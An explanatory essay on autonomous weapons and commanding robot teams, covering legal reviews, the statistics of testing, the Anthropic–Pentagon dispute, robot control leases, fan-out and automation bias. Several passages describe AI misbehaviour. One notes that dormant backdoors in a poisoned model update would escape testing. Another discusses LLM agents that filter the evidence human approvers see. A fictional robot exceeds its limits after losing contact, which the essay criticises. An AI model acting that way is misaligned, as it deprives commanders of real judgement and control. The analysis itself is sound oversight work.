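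These duties make it harder to hide a waiver, but the weapon could be in combat for a month before the committees learn of it. Two Senate bills from June 2026 go beyond reporting. The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, from Senators Coons and Reed, would put requirements for reviewing and verifying these weapons into law, so the department could not remove them by rewriting its own directive. The *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, from Senator Schiff, would set design and safety requirements.

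Britain has ratified Additional Protocol I, so it has a treaty duty to conduct legal reviews. In a June 2022 policy paper, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, the Ministry of Defence kept open the option of putting AI in weapons. It insisted on "context-appropriate human involvement" when a weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets, which can mean live supervision or limits that people set beforehand. This is close to the American position, and a British commander might also be able to leave the depot robot on overnight within preset limits. The American directive is more useful to someone running an approval because it names the officials who sign and the changes that reopen a review, while the British paper mostly states principles.

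### What testing can prove

Both American approvals depend on testing, but even a clean test record can only put an upper limit on the chance of a wrongful shot. Suppose the depot robot goes through n staged encounters and never fires wrongly. If the chance of a wrongful shot is p in each encounter, and the encounters are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers conventionally rule out any p that would make a clean record less than 5% likely. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives an upper limit on p of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

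To show that a robot fires wrongly in fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters, the army needs about 3,000 encounters without a wrongful shot. If the robot fires wrongly once, the army needs about 4,700 encounters in total, and if it does so twice, about 6,300. Even a rate of 1 in 1,000 may be too high. Fifty robots with 40 encounters a month each would have 24,000 encounters a year, and at that rate they would fire wrongly about 24 times.

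The figure also applies only to conditions like those in the trials. The next table splits 3,000 clean encounters into three groups.

| Encounters | Number, all clean | Failure rate that the tests can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Daylight, nobody surrendering | 2,400 | Above about 1 in 800 |
| Night, nobody surrendering | 570 | Above about 1 in 190 |
| Someone surrendering | 30 | Above about 1 in 10 |
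| All together | 3,000 | Above about 1 in 1,000, if real encounters come in the same mix |

Reporting only the last row would be accurate, but it would hide that the robot might shoot about one in ten people who surrender. Reviewers should ask for a separate figure for each situation in which a mistake would be unlawful.

Simulation makes it practical to run thousands of tests, but 3,000 runs of nearly the same scene provide less evidence than 3,000 independent trials. The runs also show only how the robot behaves in the simulator, which may lack the mud, glare and odd behaviour of a real depot. The directive requires realistic tests against opponents who adapt, but it calls for "sufficient confidence" without giving a number. It makes the research under secretary responsible for overseeing how minimum thresholds are set.

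A clean record strictly applies only to the software version that produced it. The directive requires tests after an update to confirm that critical safety features still work, with automated tools where feasible. An army is unlikely to stage 3,000 live encounters every month, so if it wants monthly updates, it will have to accept weaker evidence about each one or restrict what the robot may do.

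### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier may also decide that its software isn't ready for a weapon and try to restrict its use by contract. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, did this with the Pentagon. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its commercial ones and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations. But they always prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for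 lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be.

The dispute was about permission for future uses. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using any leading AI model inside an autonomous weapon. On 24 February 2026, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 27 February to agree. If it refused, the department would label it a supply-chain risk or use emergency production powers to force it to provide Claude without the limits.

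After Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. Formal designations of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk followed in early March. The law behind one of them defines that risk as an adversary sabotaging or subverting a national security system.

Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote the memo that justified the designation. The holder of that post is also one of the three officials who approve autonomous weapons before development. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic gave unrebutted evidence that it could not reach a model once the department had installed it. The government's concern later shifted to the possibility that the company might supply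 a "poisoned" update.

That concern has some merit, because thousands of trials without a failure provide little evidence against sabotage that stays dormant until a rare trigger appears. But the same is true of every supplier's model, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI.

### Two rulings that point in different directions

On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, had denied it a fair chance to respond, and had used the supply-chain law against a firm that didn't meet the law's definition. The day after Michael's side finalised the designation, Michael had emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin thought this was hard to reconcile with calling the company a hostile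 threat. Lin also said the department could choose any AI vendor it liked.

On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the government, holding that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The majority considered it the secretary's job to balance the risks of new technology. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that the two judges in the majority had suggested in May that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the vendor might be enough to justify the government's action.

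The rulings can coexist because they concern two designations under different laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief. The California case involved a defence procurement statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, and the Washington case involved a 2018 supply-chain security law, now 41 U.S.C. § 4713. A win in California therefore didn't remove the designation challenged in Washington. The courts do disagree about how much evidence a government needs before it can treat a supplier's conduct as a security risk.

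On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Its petition argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the full court would probably agree to rehear it, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

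### Who should set the limits?

Neither court had to decide whether Claude is fit to run a weapon. The government's argument about limits is mainly the democratic one that voters elect the president, who commands the armed forces, but do not elect software companies. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche said in April that military authority and operational control belong to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, added the practical argument that a vendor which reserves control over lawful uses creates uncertainty for operations that depend on it.

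That argument is strongest against requiring a company's permission during a mission. Michael claimed that Anthropic's leaders had said in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the company's limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought to restrict operational decisions beyond its usage policies. But a contract that did require such a call would put a company executive in the chain of command, and an army should refuse it.

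When both sides agree on a limit before the sale, by contrast, commanders know in advance what the product is for, as they do when a legal review approves the depot robot only against vehicles. Anthropic could argue that it knew its models' failures better than the buyer did. Allowing "all lawful uses" also leaves most of the decision to the department, since existing law permits many autonomous weapons and the department writes its own directive. Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier.

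Contracts are still a weak way to control weapons. Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude or enforce its terms technically, so it would have had to rely on the Pentagon's honesty. A competitor can also sell without the limit. The directive doesn't use the term "lethal autonomous warfare", and the parties could disagree about whether it covers a gun that shoots down drones but might hit a person.

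A limit set by law would bind the department and every supplier, and voters could hold the legislators who wrote it to account. Until Congress passes such a law, suppliers should be free to refuse a use they consider unsafe, and the department should be free to buy elsewhere. For the depot robot, the army should settle any disagreement with the supplier over use before formal development, while it can still replace the software cheaply. It should also give the supplier's list of known failures to the officials who sign the approval.

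## Setting up a chain of command for many robots

An approved robot still needs someone to give it orders. This is simple with one robot and one operator. But when several organisations bring a dozen robots to the same place, people may give conflicting orders for equally good reasons, so someone has to decide beforehand whose orders the robots will follow.

### One supervisor at a time

Emergency services already have a rule for this among people, called unity of command. Under the incident command system that American agencies use at disasters, each person takes work from only one supervisor. According to *Unity of Command*, a training page from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency, people assigned to an incident also stop reporting directly to their usual boss. A police drone pilot might therefore work for a fire captain during an incident. The incident structure is deliberately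 independent of the agencies' own hierarchies, because differences in job titles and organisation had hampered past responses.

Robots need this rule even more than people do because, like the delivery robot in the ambulance bay, they may simply follow the latest order.

A supervisor with too much to do can delegate. FEMA's *NIMS Management Characteristic* suggests about five subordinates per supervisor, and adding a level of supervisors if the group gets too large. That guideline is for people, and robots may need a different number. Everyone still has only one superior. A supervisor who delegates a task hands over some decisions but should still be responsible for choosing a capable person and setting sensible limits.

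### Driving a robot and commanding its mission

Military doctrine separates command from control. *Meaningful Human Command* quotes the Australian version, in which a commander makes decisions, leads, and holds responsibility, authority and accountability. Control is narrower and concerns how subordinates carry out orders. Commanding a robot's mission means deciding what the robot should achieve, where and within what limits, while controlling the robot means steering it, moving its arm or pointing its camera.

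One person can both drive and supervise robots, but on a busy site it often makes sense to split the roles. The driver of a search robot has to watch the rubble in front of it, while a supervisor keeps track of which rooms still need searching.

STANAG 4586, a NATO standard for drone control stations, divides control further. In a draft of its third edition, NATO defined five levels:

| Level | What a control station may do |
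|---|---|
| 1 | Receive the drone's sensor data indirectly |
| 2 | Receive the data directly from the drone |
| 3 | Control the payload, such as a camera |
| 4 | Control the drone in flight |
| 5 | Control launch and recovery |

The levels are independent of one another, so a higher level does not include the permissions of the lower ones. A station with only level 4 can fly the drone while another with only level 3 points its camera. Each station may send only the messages that its authorised level allows.

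Granting Level 3 as a whole can be risky because the standard counts weapons as payloads, so permission to control "the payload" could mean aiming a camera or releasing a bomb. The standard allows separate permission for each payload position on the aircraft, and anyone who writes an authority table for an armed drone should use that option.

NATO kept the five levels in a later edition, but they only describe control. *Standard Interfaces of Unmanned Aircraft (UA) Control System (UCS)* (2017) explicitly leaves out how skilled operators must be and how forces should organise shared operations, so users must decide who commands the mission. The standard covers only aircraft, but a newer one, STANAG 4817, provides common interfaces for unmanned systems in all domains, according to the defence publisher Janes.

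### How a robot can enforce the chain

The robot, or the server that relays its orders, has to check who sent each order and what role that person has. Otherwise the robot could obey the wrong person, even if there is a chain of command on paper. This check lets designers apply Murphy and Woods's rule that a robot should respond to people according to their roles. Everyone needs their own login, since a shared password would let people act in roles that aren't theirs.

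Logging in to a robot shouldn't be enough to move it. To move Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, a program that has logged in must also synchronise its clock, acquire a lease, and then keep the software stop active, as the company's *Robot Services* explains.

A control lease is a time-limited, exclusive right to command a robot. Boston Dynamics' *Lease Service* describes how leases work on its Spot robot. Only one program at a time can own the lease, and Spot rejects movement commands from any other. Other programs can still read data, such as camera images, without a lease. The arm, gripper and legs can have separate owners. An owner can also delegate control by issuing a sub-lease, for example to navigation software.

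Each new lease has a higher number than the last, and Spot treats the highest number as the current one. If one program held lease 5 and another now holds lease 6, Spot rejects every command under lease 5, including commands under its sub-leases. This prevents a command delayed by a bad network from taking effect after another program has taken control.

A lease keeps two people from driving a robot at once but doesn't decide which of them should drive. Spot has a command that takes the lease by force. Boston Dynamics wants it used only by a human who knows what they are taking control from, but other companies' software can make this easy to forget. DroneDeploy's "acquire" command for Spot sounds ordinary but takes the lease by force if someone else holds it. If everyone on a site uses software like that, the robot goes back to following whoever took control last.

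The NATO standard is somewhat stricter. A drone rejects a second station's request for control unless that station commands an override, and the override fails if the current controller is also asserting an override. Whoever controls the aircraft can always reclaim its payload. However, the request message has no field for the sender's rank or reasons, so the people who set up the system must decide in advance which stations may override which.

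They also need an order of priority for conflicting commands. A stop command should come first, followed by fixed safety limits such as a maximum height, then the lease holder's orders, and finally the robot's own plan. A senior officer who disagrees with the lease holder should transfer the lease instead of sending competing orders.

More people should be able to stop a robot than to drive it. Someone who sees a track about to roll over a colleague's leg has no time to request a lease. Spot keeps the two rights separate. According to the developer blog mikelikesrobots, nobody can drive it unless someone can press the emergency stop, either on the tablet or in a separate program. Pressing stop shouldn't give a person control of the robot, or people would use it to take over when they disagree with the driver. The lease holder should restart the robot after checking with whoever stopped it.

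When control of a robot passes from one person to another, both people need to know. The outgoing driver should describe the robot's task, battery level and surroundings, and control should switch only after the incoming driver accepts. Otherwise each may think the other is driving. The NATO standard includes messages for handing over a drone and lets every station see who controls what.

Leases also have to expire, or a broken tablet could lock everyone out. On Spot, the owner's program sends a regular signal to keep its lease. If the signal stops for long enough, the lease becomes "stale" and another program may acquire it, but if the owner returns first, the lease becomes valid again. The time limit has to be long enough to outlast brief radio dropouts but short enough that a robot isn't left without a commander for long. Expiry doesn't determine what the robot does while it is out of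 contact, so the team has to plan that separately.

The system should log every order, refusal, override and handover. A Spot lease includes a list of the programs that have held it, which Boston Dynamics suggests using for debugging. An investigator would also need people's names, because several drivers may have shared one tablet.

### Twelve robots at a collapsed building

Suppose an apartment block has collapsed. The fire service brings four tracked search robots and two drones. The police bring two drones and a wheeled camera robot, and a demolition contractor brings two remote-controlled excavators and a survey drone. None of the machines is armed.

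FEMA's *Lesson 2 Overview* allows either a single incident commander or a unified command, in which several agencies lead together. Joint leadership can work for setting objectives, but it may be too slow when two agencies want the same drone, so even a unified command should name one person to settle disputes over robots. On this site, a senior fire officer is the incident commander, with four supervisors.

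| Robots | Who sets their tasks | Who drives them | Who else may use the cameras | Who replaces an absent supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four search robots (fire service) | Rescue supervisor | Fire service drivers | The contractor's engineer may watch | Deputy rescue supervisor |
| Two fire service drones and the contractor's survey drone | Air supervisor | Their usual pilots | The rescue and police supervisors may watch; the engineer may point the survey drone's camera | Senior fire service pilot |
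| Two drones and one wheeled robot (police) | Police supervisor | Police pilots and driver | The air supervisor may watch | Deputy police supervisor |
| Two excavators (contractor) | Works supervisor | Contractor's drivers | The rescue supervisor may watch | Nobody, until the incident commander appoints someone |

The table groups the robots mainly by task. The survey drone belongs to the contractor, but its pilot takes tasks only from the air supervisor, who works for the fire service. Each supervisor holds the main leases for their robots and gives the drivers sub-leases. Only the incident commander can move a robot from one supervisor to another. Any supervisor, any driver, and the site's safety officer can stop any robot. The excavators have no automatic replacement supervisor because one wrong scoop could bury a survivor.

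The first failure occurs when two agencies give orders to the same robot. The survey drone is watching a cracked wall above a rescue team when the police supervisor orders it to look for a man who has slipped through the cordon. The drone rejects the order because the police don't hold its lease, and its reply names the lease's current owner, as Spot's does. The police supervisor can then call the air supervisor, who might share the camera feed or offer another drone. If they can't agree, the incident commander decides. If the police get the drone, the handover gives the air supervisor time to warn the rescue team. If the police could take the drone by force, it might fly off while the rescuers still thought someone was watching the wall.

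Next, the rescue supervisor's tablet loses its connection while the search robots are under the rubble. The drivers' links still work, so they can carry on with their current tasks. On Spot, any program could acquire the leases once they became stale, so the site's software should reserve them for the deputy. When the deputy takes over a robot, its lease number rises from 5 to 6. But the driver's sub-lease came from lease 5, so the robot rejects the driver's commands as well. The deputy should therefore take over one robot at a time, starting with those standing still, and give each driver a new sub-lease before moving on.

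A few minutes later the supervisor's tablet reconnects and sends an old order to enter a stairwell that has since flooded. The robot rejects the order because it comes under lease 5. The supervisor should hear from the deputy what has changed before taking back control of the robots.

The third failure occurs when a robot crosses into another agency's area. A police drone follows the man over the rubble, where rescuers have called for silence so they can listen for survivors. Automatically transferring the drone to the rescue supervisor as soon as it crosses the boundary would give it to someone who knows nothing about its task or battery level. A drone flying along the boundary would also keep changing commanders.

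A better rule is that the police keep command while the rescue supervisor decides which robots may enter. Besides the right to stop the drone, the supervisor needs the right to order any robot to leave the area by a safe route, because a stopped drone would hover over the rubble and keep making noise. This is a small exception to unity of command, but the supervisor still can't give the drone a new task. If the police want to continue the search over the rubble, they have to ask the supervisor's permission.

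### Replacing "control" with "command"

So far, supervisors have given tasks to people, who drive the robots. If a robot can plan for itself, its supervisor can give it the task directly. *Meaningful Human Command* proposes that armies organise their robots this way, and that "meaningful human command" replace "meaningful human control" as the standard. Devitt introduced the new term in 2023 and proposed directives that set out in advance what a weapon may do, much as patients leave instructions about future medical care.

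The 2026 proposal is based on mission command, which many Western armies say they practise. A commander explains a mission's purpose, intended result and limits, then lets subordinates decide how to carry it out. According to the proposal, control depends too heavily on constant supervision, which an enemy can disrupt by jamming the radio link. Supervision also slows a robot down, which removes much of the reason to use one.

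A fictional example in the paper shows how this would work. A soldier is wounded, and aircraft can't reach the unit safely. The commander tells an autonomous vehicle to take the soldier to a field hospital, and the vehicle offers three routes. The commander picks one that is partly hidden by trees and tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed. If a detour would add more than 5% to the journey time, the vehicle must notify the commander and recommend what to do. Before leaving, the vehicle repeats the order and its main limits.

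Dust on the track slows the vehicle, adding 2–3%, which is within its limit. Then a fallen tree forces a detour that would add 7%. The vehicle tries to notify the commander and takes the detour even though the message doesn't get through. The commander approves the detour afterwards.

The detour sets a bad precedent, although the paper treats it as a good use of initiative and a sensible soldier might well have done the same. A robot that loses contact should never gain authority that its commander didn't give it, because an enemy could then loosen its limits with a jammer. That matters much more if the limit is the area in which an armed robot may search for targets. The commander should have said in advance what to do without a link, such as accepting a delay of up to 10% and otherwise waiting under cover.

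Another gap in the proposal is that it relies on holding the whole military unit accountable, which could make it hard to trace responsibility to a particular person. It also leaves unity of command among robots to future research, although that problem arises quickly, as in the collapsed building example. Still, the distinction between command and control is useful, because a supervisor can't steer twelve robots but can decide what each is for. That is a good reason to add a standard for command, but it doesn't justify dropping the standard for control.

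The NATO standard already supports a simple kind of delegation. A control station can send a drone a list of activities with constraints, for example that it must do something after waypoint 3 and before waypoint 9. The drone reports whether it can meet each constraint and sends an update if that changes during the flight. The constraints have fixed formats, which avoids ambiguity but limits the operator to constraints that the designers anticipated.

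### When an AI agent passes on the orders

Plain language is a more flexible way to command robots. In January 2026, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced a $100 million prize for software that lets people direct many autonomous vehicles by describing what they want. Davidovic (2026) argued in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* that such software would probably rely on AI agents built on large language models. An agent would stand between the commander and the robots, like a junior officer between a general and the troops.

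Davidovic objects that this moves judgement away from the commander. Suppose a commander tells an agent to find out which of several trucks holds a hostage. The agent decides what the order means, divides it into smaller goals and sends sensors to look. It also decides when the evidence is good enough and whether to ask a person. Its memory of earlier missions may change all these decisions, so it can respond differently to two situations that look the same to the commander.

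A human may still approve the final strike, but Davidovic considers that insufficient if an agent chose the evidence. The approval may be "window-dressing" when the agent has filtered everything the human sees. Davidovic compares this to a police officer who tells a prosecutor that a suspect was nearby and owned the right type of gun, but leaves out the suspect's alibi. The prosecutor signs the charge, but an innocent person ends up in court because of the evidence the officer chose.

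One reply is that developers and commanders exercise judgement when they design, test and deploy the agent. Davidovic thinks their intentions become too remote once the agent has reinterpreted them and changed its plan several times. Another reply is that people can monitor the agent as it works. But it handles so much data so quickly that they would probably need a second AI system to monitor it, and would then be judging that system's reports.

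The objection does not rule out ordinary armies. Human staff officers also interpret orders and choose what a general sees, but the general can question them, and a court can punish one who hides evidence. In Davidovic's analogy, a police officer can be blamed for leaving out the alibi, but if an agent leaves it out, nobody between the evidence and the decision can be held responsible.

The objection therefore seems right about agents that select evidence for lethal strikes, which are Davidovic's main concern, but it is much weaker for an agent that divides a search area among three drones. Machines already delegate to each other at a low level. On Spot, for example, the navigation software gives a sub-lease to the software that carries out movement commands, which does not remove any human judgement about the mission.

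Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026) takes a firmer line on the UN draft's reference to a responsible chain of command, insisting that such chains "will and must always be human". *Meaningful Human Command* would let a machine divide up a mission and delegate parts of it to other machines, and would give robots something like a rank. These positions are compatible only if the machine passes on a person's authority without having any of its own. A robot's "rank" could then show which tasks it may perform, but could never entitle it to overrule a human.

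### Limits on what a machine may delegate

Davidovic considers a ban on these agents unrealistic and instead recommends better testing, stronger oversight and some rules that the language model doesn't interpret. The paper also calls for limits on how far human judgement may be from the outcome. For a team of robots, these ideas suggest several rules:

- A named person gives the agent its authority for one mission, and the agent can't pass on more than it received.
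- Ordinary software enforces the limits on area, time and permitted actions, so the agent can't reinterpret them.
- That software also decides when the agent must ask a person, and if nobody answers, the agent keeps to its existing limits or stops.
- Before starting, the agent turns the order into a short list of tasks and limits, which the supervisor confirms.
- The agent may direct robots but can't hand its job to another agent without a person's approval.
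- Developers test the agent with the memory it will use, and the log records when that memory affects a decision.
- Before a decision that could cost a life, a person sees the original evidence, including what the agent rejected.

At the collapsed building, the air supervisor might ask an agent to search the north side with three drones. The agent would propose an area for each drone, a maximum height and a finishing time. Once the supervisor confirmed these limits, the agent could move a drone to cover for another with a low battery, but it couldn't borrow a police drone or extend the search to the south side.

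Suppose the rescue supervisor also uses an agent that recommends where to dig based on sound recordings, heat images and phone signals. It recommends the east side and discards a faint tapping in the west as noise from a pipe. The supervisor signs the order to dig, but the agent has in effect decided whom the rescuers reach first. This is the problem that worries Davidovic, and it can arise without weapons. The supervisor should be able to see that the agent rejected the tapping, and someone who knows what trapped people sound like should listen to the recording.

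That check becomes impractical if the agent rejects thousands of signals an hour. At a rescue site, it may still be worth using the agent and checking a sample of the signals it rejects, because ignoring its recommendations could also lead to deaths. An army choosing whom to attack can usually wait or hold fire. If people can't examine the evidence an agent left out, the army shouldn't let that agent decide what the person approving a strike will see.

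## How many robots one person can supervise

How many robots one person can supervise depends mainly on how often each robot needs help and how long that help takes. Naming one supervisor for a dozen robots makes it clear who gives the orders, but that person may not have time to look after them all.

### Calculating fan-out

Engineers call the number of robots one person can supervise at once the fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measured a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, which is how long it performs acceptably with nobody attending to it. Interaction time is how long a person then needs to get it working properly again. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, started from a formula that earlier researchers had proposed:

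fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose each robot can run alone for 120 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of help. While one robot runs alone, the operator can help six others for 20 seconds each, so the fan-out is 120/20 + 1 = 7.

Robots often wait for that help, because the operator is busy with another robot or hasn't noticed the problem. Cummings and Mitchell therefore added waiting time to interaction time. If each robot waits 20 seconds, the fan-out drops to 120/(20 + 20) + 1 = 4. This is a rough correction, since a robot waiting in a queue doesn't take up the operator's time. Cummings and Mitchell meant the result as an upper limit, not a prediction.

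Each robot in the example needs 20 seconds of attention in every 140, so even without any waiting, seven robots would keep the operator busy every second. Cummings and Mitchell cited studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Five robots would take up 71% of the operator's time and four would take up 57%, so four is the safer number on this measure too.

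The formula works only if the robots are alike, fail independently and call for help at evenly spaced times. Real robots often fail together. If a dust cloud blinds all seven at once, the last one waits two minutes for help. Even if they fail independently, their calls will overlap. When one robot needs help, the chance that none of the other six does is at most (6/7)⁶, or 40%, so the robot has to wait more often than not. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a study of robots that learn manual tasks, extrapolates from trials with one robot to estimate that ten would keep an operator busy only 8.5% to 30.8% of the time, depending on the task. But it warns that these averages put no limit on how many alerts can come at once or how long a robot may wait.

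The operator also has to judge how long to leave each robot alone. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the time a robot can run by itself from the time its operator thinks it can. If a nervous operator checks the robot every 60 seconds when it could run for 120, the fan-out is only 60/20 + 1 = 4. An overconfident operator who comes back after 240 seconds may find that the robot has been stuck for half that time. In the paper's experiment, the two most common models both overestimated how many robots people could supervise.

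In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, the biggest delays came from operators not noticing a problem. Twelve people, most with military or flying experience, each supervised four simulated drones attacking air defences. In the busier of two half-hour sessions, this inattention accounted for 72% of the waiting time. Including waiting time in the calculation cut the estimated fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on which software the operator had. Only three people used each version of the software, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere.

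### When a person has to approve each attack

For armed robots, the number of requests to fire matters more than the number of robots. An operator who receives three requests a minute and needs 25 seconds to examine each one has 75 seconds of work every minute, a load of 125%. In an hour, the operator can examine 144 of the 180 requests.

The operator could approve or reject the other 36 requests without looking at them, or let them queue. If they queue, the operator is 15 minutes behind by the end of the hour, and civilians may have walked into the target area since the robot sent its request. An operator who answers all 180 within the hour can spend an average of at most 20 seconds on each.

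If the operator has only a veto, 36 attacks go ahead unexamined. Deadlines make this worse. In the most automated version of Cummings and Mitchell's simulation, the drones fired unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. If two such warnings arrive together and the operator spends 25 seconds on one, five seconds remain for the other. The operator is still on the loop and can still veto the second attack, but has no real chance to judge it. Requiring approval is safer because the drones then don't fire if a request goes unanswered, although an operator with a long queue will be tempted to clear it quickly.

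To keep the load below 70%, this operator should receive no more than about 100 requests an hour. The 70% figure comes from studies of tasks other than approving attacks, so starting lower would be sensible.

### One commander and a hundred robots

One person has directed more than a hundred robots in OFFSET, a programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, so seven may seem very few. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) concludes that one person can.

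In November 2021, their team took up to 139 drones and 44 ground vehicles to a mock town at Fort Campbell, a US Army base, and added up to 100 simulated vehicles. A commander wearing a virtual-reality headset directed the swarm. According to Oregon State University's *One person can supervise swarm of 100 robots, study finds*, the commander chose a "play" (a term from American football), such as inspecting the outside of a building, and could make small adjustments. Software then picked suitable vehicles nearby, and fresh drones replaced those with low batteries. The simple fan-out formula doesn't fit here, because one command can occupy dozens of robots.

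An algorithm estimated the commanders' workload from measurements such as heart rate, breathing and speech, and classed 3.2% of its 12,181 estimates as overload. Watching the swarm was a large part of the job, but the commanders couldn't wear an eye tracker under the headset, so the team took the visual workload from a model of a different task. Only two people served as commander, and both had worked on the project since 2017. Colleagues changed batteries, watched for safety hazards and told the commander which plays to run. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), about a swarm built for the same programme, lists five human roles, including a health engineer who looked after the swarm.

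The commanders had trouble when they couldn't rely on the software. One felt "red lined" while picking out simulated drones one by one, knowing that launching a real one by mistake could endanger the safety crew. The same commander said they "were flying blind" when position reports fell at least half a minute behind.

In the trials, printed tags represented fighters, civilians and bombs, and the vehicles' cameras could read them easily. Nobody had to decide whether a person was surrendering. The trials are good evidence that a trained person with a support team can direct a hundred robots, but they don't show that one person can judge the attacks a hundred armed robots might propose.

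Other experiments also suggest the limit depends on the task. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood found diminishing returns beyond about eight robots in a simulated search. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that some swarm tasks have no such plateau.

Changes in team size can also affect a supervisor's workload and accuracy. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) had 34 people watch seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones and name the colour of one that vanished. For a given number of drones, people tended to report a lower workload just after a small increase than just after a small decrease, although several described decreases as a relief. Sudden increases of eight or more drones made them less accurate. A supervisor taking over a colleague's robots should therefore take them a few at a time, though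 people who direct robots may respond differently from people who only watch.

Robotaxi companies already supervise large fleets. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistance agents on duty for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. If all the cars were on the road and each asked for 30 seconds of help about once every half hour, the agents would be busy 70% of the time. Outsiders can't check whether the cars need help more often than that. Senator Ed Markey questioned seven companies, including Waymo, and said none disclosed how often its agents intervene, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

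Better autonomy lets a robot work longer without attention (its neglect time), which raises the calculated number of robots one person can supervise (the fan-out). But *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026), a review, cites research suggesting that greater automation may make supervisors complacent. Supervisors can therefore find it harder to manage a robot's failures when those failures are rare.

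### Whether people catch the machine's mistakes

An operator with plenty of time may still accept a wrong recommendation. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Most then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. With AI advice, the estimated chance of switching was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. A little familiarity with AI may therefore make people trust it more than none would. Switching wasn't always a mistake, because the advice was sometimes right.

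Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The comparison used the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against a guide. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of these trials and the public in 9.0%. These percentages understate how often people followed wrong advice when they received it, because they include trials in which the AI was right. In trials with wrong advice, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

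Both groups more often made the opposite mistake, rejecting correct advice in about 45% of trials. That mistake can also kill people, as in a 1988 case that Kahn and colleagues recount. The combat system on the USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the plane down. Simply telling operators to distrust the machine would therefore be bad advice.

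West Point's training may explain why the cadets did better, but the comparison can't prove it. The cadets were volunteers who knew more about AI, and they took the test three years after the public did.

The experiments may also understate automation bias in real approvals. Participants identified the aircraft themselves before they saw the AI's answer, whereas someone who approves a robot's request sees the machine's answer first. Kahn and colleagues cite a research review in which people made more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Operators may therefore become less watchful as the machines improve.

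### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

American Patriot batteries made this kind of mistake in combat when they shot down two friendly jets during the invasion of Iraq. On 23 March 2003, a battery wrongly classified a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The battery's crew fired under the rules for self-defence, according to The Cove's *Lessons learned blue blue air defence capabilities*, and both men on board the Tornado died. In early April, a Patriot missile killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) also describes an American jet firing on a Patriot radar.

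Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites an official count of nine relevant ballistic missile attacks in the first 30 days of combat, against 41,000 friendly aircraft sorties. A system that correctly identified 99.99% of those sorties would still mistake about four of them for missiles. If it also detected all nine real attacks, nearly a third of its warnings would be about friendly aircraft.

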